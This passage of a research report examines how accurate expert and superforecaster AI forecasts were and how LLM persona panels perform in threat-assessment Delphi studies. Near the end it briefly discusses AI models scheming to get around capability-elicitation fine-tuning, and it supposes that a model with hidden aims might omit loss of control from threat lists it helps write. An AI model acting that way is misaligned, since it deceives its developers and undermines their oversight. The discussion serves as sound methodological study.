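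By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three concern the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

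| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts were closer to the truth on all four questions. If the questions are independent tests, the combined outcome was about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But fast progress in language models probably caused all four results. If they count as only one test, the experts' advantage falls to a factor of two to four.

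The Olympiad is also an example of Condorcet's reversal. If the institute had asked the participants in 2022 to vote on whether AI would reach gold-medal level by July 2025, nearly all would presumably have voted no. A panel ten times as large would have given the same wrong answer with more confidence.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on some questions about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate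 about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions.

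The tournament gives unusually direct evidence that pooling forecasts improves accuracy. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the median would have beaten about 84% of the participants. It may also have beaten a forecast of no change, but extending the past trend was at least as accurate as the median.

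The institute had also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risks to humanity. So the experts' greater accuracy about AI's abilities doesn't show that they were more accurate about extinction.

### How later forecasts fared

In its next project, the institute asks a larger panel about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include leading computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. AI progress has already exceeded several of the panel's median forecasts.

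In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven famous mathematical questions, and people had solved only one of them. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. About a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

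The panel had allowed 15 years for the event, and the most confident quarter of its members turned out to be the most accurate. Someone who relied on the median would have planned for a much slower arrival, although the event happening doesn't refute a forecast of 60%.

The panel made a similar mistake about programming. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The advance was therefore smaller than the percentages suggest, but it still came about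 five years earlier than the median expert expected.

The 2026 survey asked about the longest software tasks that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, a measure used by the research organisation METR. Task length is the time a human expert would take. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

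Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also shows that the two groups had switched positions since the 2022 tournament, when the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts. The superforecasters now expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. The tournament result therefore did not mean that experts always expect faster progress.

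The two groups have also moved closer on AI's overall impact. Participants rated its likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, probably because both groups had watched AI improve. They had converged less on extinction after arguing about it in the tournament, though extinction is a much more contentious question.

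Experts can also be wrong about what AI can already do. In a biosecurity study by the Forecasting Research Institute (July 2025), most experts expected AI to reach a certain level of ability only after 2030, although it had already done so. Experts usually judge the present better than the future, but AI changes so fast that their knowledge of it can be out of date. A threat panel should therefore begin with a briefing on current systems, which takes little effort and corrects an error that pooling can't.

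These misses were all in the same direction, so averaging couldn't cancel them. The panel's disagreements are still informative. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Consulting a single expert would hide about half of the uncertainty. On the mathematics question, the most useful result was that a quarter of the panel thought success very likely, which the median alone would not have shown.

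### From answered questions to threats

Averaging works the same way for estimates about threats as for estimates about telephones. If a panel estimates the yearly losses from AI-assisted fraud, the squared error of its mean can't exceed the average squared error of its members' estimates. Judging by the experiments, the estimate will probably improve somewhat if members answer privately, exchange reasons and then answer privately again. These are good reasons to prefer a panel's estimate to that of one expert picked at random.

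Such evidence is much weaker for events that have never happened, mainly because nobody can score the forecasts. If humanity survives until 2100, the experts who gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters who gave 0.38% will both look right. Someone who had considered the two groups equally credible would then have reason to favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%. Forecasts with nearer deadlines and higher probabilities are slightly easier to test. The panel of 272 put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5%. If a sceptic said 2.15% and five years passed without such a catastrophe, someone who had trusted both equally would have reason to favour the sceptic by only 55% to 45%.

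An expert who predicts AI benchmarks accurately could still be wrong about catastrophes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so accurate benchmark forecasts may help show who understands the pace of AI. But a catastrophe also depends on what criminals, companies and governments do with the technology, and on how well defences keep up.

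For the same reason, a facilitator shouldn't raise a panel's probabilities of harm just because experts have underestimated AI. Adjusting the panel's timing makes more sense. If a threat becomes possible only when AI can do a certain task, and the panel expects AI to do it in 2032, the report should also consider what would follow if AI could do it next year.

None of this evidence helps to judge whether a list is complete, because Dalkey's students, Brockhoff's bankers and the tournament's forecasters all answered questions that someone else had written.

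Researchers could score more of a threat study's forecasts than they usually do. The lower levels on the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used don't require a disaster, so in 2030 someone could work out which level each of the 24 threats had reached and compare it with the forecasts. They would need agreed rules for deciding how much of the harm AI had caused, ideally written before the results are known. The scores would show whether experts who expected severe harm had been closer to the outcome than those who expected little, though not whether the panel was right about catastrophe.

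## AI models as panellists and list editors

Experts are scarce, expensive and slow to reply, so researchers have begun giving some of the experts' work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model can suggest threats, merge lists as ChatGPT did in Kyiv, or stand in for the panel and its facilitator in estimating probabilities. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence of success at the others, since a model that produces long lists of threats may still be poor at judging which are likely.

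### Writing threats

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had a model list the risks of four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy for children, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying. They used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming exercise in which people ask what a new technology would lead to, then what those consequences would lead to, and so on.

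Six simulated participants, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, went through three rounds without seeing one another's answers. Each had a one-word attitude to AI, ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a pilot without these attitudes, more than 90% of the consequences in the last round were harmful, so the balance between good and bad outcomes depended heavily on the prompt. The researchers repeated the exercise 30 times for each use. An average run gave 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot. After the model filtered out the benefits and removed duplicates, 27 risks remained for the toy and 47 for the griefbot.

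For comparison, 42 experts and 42 members of the public did the same exercise individually, some with AI suggestions and some without. Experts without AI help produced 7 to 17 different risks per use, even after the researchers pooled their answers. With AI help, they produced 23 to 32.

Another 290 experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 103 of the model's 110 risks to be systemic, meaning the harm could spread widely through society. Among the risks listed by experts who had worked without AI, the share judged systemic ranged from 12% for the griefbot to 100% for the assisted-dying app. But the raters considered the human-written risks more likely and more severe, though less novel.

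The model's lead on systemic risks comes partly from its instructions, because the prompt for the last round asked for systemic consequences and defined them. The model listed large-scale risks, such as lawsuits over AI avatars overloading courts worldwide. Some of the gap in likelihood may also come from the raters, because one group of 170 experts rated only the model's risks and another group of 120 rated only the human ones. The raters also seem to have been generous, giving the griefbot risks an average likelihood of 3.57 out of 5 even though the list included a collapse of the legal and moral frameworks for personal identity.

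Seven senior specialists were stricter and accepted about 75% of the model's risks as systemic. They rejected some that apply to any AI system, such as data breaches, and others that griefbots could hardly cause, such as a collapse of social cohesion. They also added 19 risks. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and no adult would ever hear of it. Another was electronic waste from discarded toys. The model had produced no environmental risks for any of the four uses.

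The number of different risks levelled off after about 20 runs, which shows only that this model was producing few new ones under these prompts. The list was still incomplete, since the specialists made 19 additions. The same levelling-off with a varied human panel would suggest a nearly complete list.

Nobody compared the lists with actual events, so the study can't show whether the model or the experts named more of the harms that will occur. A test on past harms would be unfair, since the model's training data may describe them. But Fröhling and colleagues have published their lists, so someone could record the harms from companion chatbots over the next few years and count how many were on each list and how many on none.

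### Filtering and merging

The same study automated the editing. Each simulated participant labelled its own consequences as risks, benefits or unclear. The study checked 75 of these labels against the majority view of three of its authors. The model correctly labelled all 25 risks, but it also labelled as risks two consequences that the majority considered unclear. That is a very good result, but telling harm from benefit is much easier than deciding whether two entries describe the same threat.

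To remove duplicates, another model started with one participant's list and went through the other five in turn, adding whatever was new. In the one run that the researchers examined in detail, it cut 27 risks to 25. They used a numerical measure to confirm that the two deleted entries belonged to the pairs with the most similar wording.

This check could reveal wrong deletions but not missed duplicates, and the model seems to have missed several. The published list for the companion chatbot has separate entries for a decline in physical and mental health, a decline in mental health, and a rise in mental health emergencies, all of which burden health services. Most human editors would merge at least two of these. The totals of 27 and 47 therefore probably overstate how many distinct risks the model found. The order of the lists also matters, because the model keeps whichever wording comes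 first.

### Estimating in place of a panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used models for every role in a Delphi, including facilitator. (This is not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiments.) *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) had already used a similar arrangement.

The panel for cybersecurity questions had five personas, which are written descriptions of the kind of expert a model should imitate. They were a defensive security specialist, an analyst of malicious software, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona received the same evidence and gave an estimate with reasons. A model acting as mediator then summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without naming anyone, and the personas answered again.

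The researchers first tested the panel's estimates against known results. They showed the panel how well various AI agents had done on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked it to estimate one agent's success rate, which they had left out. On three benchmarks, estimates from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average of the other agents. Memory explains little of this accuracy, since the models were off by 13 to 19 points when asked to recall scores from the oldest benchmark.

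These are strong results on a narrow task. The panel was filling one gap in a table of similar cases, and no such table exists for AI catastrophes. The personas' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Each estimate came from a single round, so the test doesn't show whether the mediator or the second round improved the answers.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human panels on quantities that nobody can look up. In one earlier study, two human panels estimated the chance that an attacker could write malicious software with AI's help, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel, and Opus 4.1 within 13. In the ransomware exercise from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the models' probabilities were also close to the nine experts', but some of the models' estimates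 of quantities were not. The table shows the median answers for the most capable AI system in the exercise.

| Quantity | Before AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives 12,000 attempts for the human experts and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, about 13 times as many. The models' answers also diverged from the experts' on long-range questions about melting ice sheets. In general, the models were close to human panels near a known starting point and less close further from it, which is discouraging for using them on threats that have never happened. The human answers may also be wrong.

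The main advantage of AI models is that they are faster and cheaper than human experts. Running the ransomware exercise on GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost $11, while human experts can need a month of part-time work.

### Four personas make the same mistake

One question in the ransomware exercise shows both the danger and the usefulness of such panels. The researchers wanted an estimate of how AI would change the average ransom among victims who pay, which the briefing sheet gave as $550,000. The sheet also gave the share of victims who pay, 30%. On both models, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The human experts all used the intended $550,000.

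Feedback then made Opus 4.1's results worse. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was notably higher. That persona, the only one that had read the question as intended, cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 and said it did so because it was an outlier. On GPT-5.1, the persona in the same position kept its figure and explained that the others had probably included the chance of payment in their estimates.

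Because the models' reasoning was recorded, Lorenz and Fritz could find the cause, reword the question and ask it again. Every persona's first estimate was then within 6% of $550,000. A facilitator who had tested the questionnaire on a model first could have fixed the wording before any expert saw it.

### A hybrid panel and a panel of fifty

Models can also join human experts on a panel instead of replacing them. In Speed and Metwally (2025), *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, a human facilitator put the same questions about insomnia and fitness training to six senior experts and to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini gave the same broad answer as most of the experts on 19 of the 20 insomnia questions. On the remaining one, it endorsed a class of sleeping drugs without reservation, while the experts were cautious about long-term data.

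Speed and Metwally, who did the study at Google, also report that Gemini matched 38 of 40 conclusions from earlier expert panels and guidelines, although their discussion section gives the figure as 84% of 32 conclusions. Neither figure is good evidence, because the conclusions were already public when Google trained the model, and telling it to use only older sources can't erase what it learned.

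The experts often cited experience or practicality as reasons for their insomnia answers, but Gemini never did. That would be a serious gap in a threat study. For example, it takes someone who has worked night shifts to point out that nobody reads the alarms, even if the literature describes how the alarm system works.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used a much larger simulated panel to estimate how likely various objections to a safety case were to hold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The panel had 50 members in 40 roles, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and answered in up to five rounds.

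The first test of the panel used 100 Metaculus questions whose answers became known after the model's training. The panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, although they had more recent information. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 30 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't show which events were more likely. The panel also gave more weight to members whose answers changed least between rounds, which rewards stubbornness as much as knowledge.

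### Why fifty personas are not fifty experts

Personas run on one model have the same training, so they will tend to make the same errors, as they did on the ransom question. Suppose that the errors of any two personas have a correlation of 0.8, a figure invented for illustration. By the formula for correlated errors, five personas are equivalent to 1.19 independent experts, and 50 are equivalent to 1.24. The extra 45 personas would add very little at any high correlation.

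Personas also seem to add little variety, judging by Lorenz and Fritz's figures. In the first round of the ransomware exercise, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models fell only to 4.4. A reader who saw only one model's final answers would think the panel was nearly unanimous.

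A panel of several AI models can provide far fewer independent opinions than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on how one sentence related to another. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Keeping only the best model from each developer gave 1.9, so using different developers didn't help. Human groups were roughly twice as independent as the models.

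Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) got a somewhat better result in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They found more shared error among the most accurate models, including models from different companies, so better models may not solve the problem. Neither study included questions about threats, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Two or three models are still clearly better than one, but their agreement deserves much less trust than the same agreement among people.

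Another reply is that the facilitator can supply evidence, so the panel depends less on what the model learned in training. This does help. On two of the three benchmarks, the panels' estimates were worse than useless when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, and very accurate when they revealed them. But most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, which let the models use what they already knew about each system. A shared briefing can also mislead every panellist at once, as the ransom sheet did.

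Detailed personas don't reliably reproduce real people either. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had six models imitate six security professionals, using details such as each person's role, industry and experience. The professionals often disagreed with one another, while the models tended towards moderate, textbook answers that rarely matched theirs. In simulated surveys from 2017 to 2025, the models' answers also didn't follow changes in what practitioners reported. The models were fairly old, and newer ones may do better, but a panel on AI threats especially needs people who notice what has changed.

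Human review is the most convincing reply, since the specialists in the study by Fröhling and colleagues removed weak risks and added missing ones. They also liked having a list to start from. However, the business students who saw sample objectives then missed more of their own, and a long list from a model could narrow experts' thinking in the same way. Experts should therefore write their own lists before they see the model's.

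### Asking AI systems about threats from AI

The panel of 50 personas judged eight objections to the safety case and gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that AI models might scheme and get around the fine-tuning meant to reveal what they can do. This was the only objection about AI systems acting against their developers.

The result has innocent explanations, although it looks suspicious. Scheming may really have been less likely than the other problems, most of which were ordinary failings of companies and tests. The objection also required that models both scheme and succeed, whereas several others required only that something "may" happen. Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times and got similar figures, but asking the same model the same question again can't distinguish these explanations from a bias. A better test would be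 to reword the objections so that they are equally strong, and put them to human specialists and to models from other developers.

There are several reasons to expect some bias in threat lists written by AI models. Developers decide in training how their models talk about AI, and they have a commercial interest in what the models say about it. They also train models to refuse some requests about weapons, which may leave entries vague where a panel needs detail. A model's training data includes many published threat lists, so the model can easily repeat familiar dangers, including those from AI, without adding anything. If a model did have aims that it hid from its developers, it could also leave them out of a threat list.

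A facilitator can deal with much of this by treating what a model includes differently from what it omits. Experts can judge a threat on its merits whether a person or a model suggested it. But a model leaving out loss of control, or calling it unlikely, is no reason to drop it from the list.

### Dividing the work

| Job | What a model can do | What people should keep | How to check the model |
|---|---|---|---|
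| Writing | Suggest threats after the experts have finished their own lists | Deciding which suggestions to accept | Mix its threats with the experts', unlabelled, and have the same people rate both |
| Merging | Propose entries that may match | Approving every merge | Plant reworded duplicates, and pairs that share words but not meaning, and count its mistakes |
| Estimating | Try out the questionnaire, and estimate minor quantities that have plenty of data | Estimating the chance of serious harm | Include quantities with known values, and compare models from several developers |
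| Moderating | Draft the summary between rounds | Editing it, with the original comments attached | Ask panellists with unusual answers whether it gives their reasons fairly |

When a model suggests threats, the facilitator should ask for each category separately, including technical and environmental harm, where Fröhling and colleagues found models to be weak. The facilitator should also record which entries came from the model and leave them out when counting how many experts named a threat.

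A model used for merging is worth running several times, with the entries in a different order each time. A person needs to decide on any pair that it groups in some runs and separates in others. The two human coders should finish their own grouping before they see the model's, or their agreement will partly reflect its suggestions.

The report should list model estimates in a separate column from the experts' answers. It should include each model's first-round answers, because the later rounds hide most of the disagreement. Averaging the model estimates with the experts' answers would let the facilitator outvote the panel by adding personas. The report should also give the exact model version and the full prompts. If a later study uses a newer model, the researchers should first give that model the old questions and the old evidence. Otherwise, nobody will know whether different estimates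 reflect a change in the threat or only the change of model.
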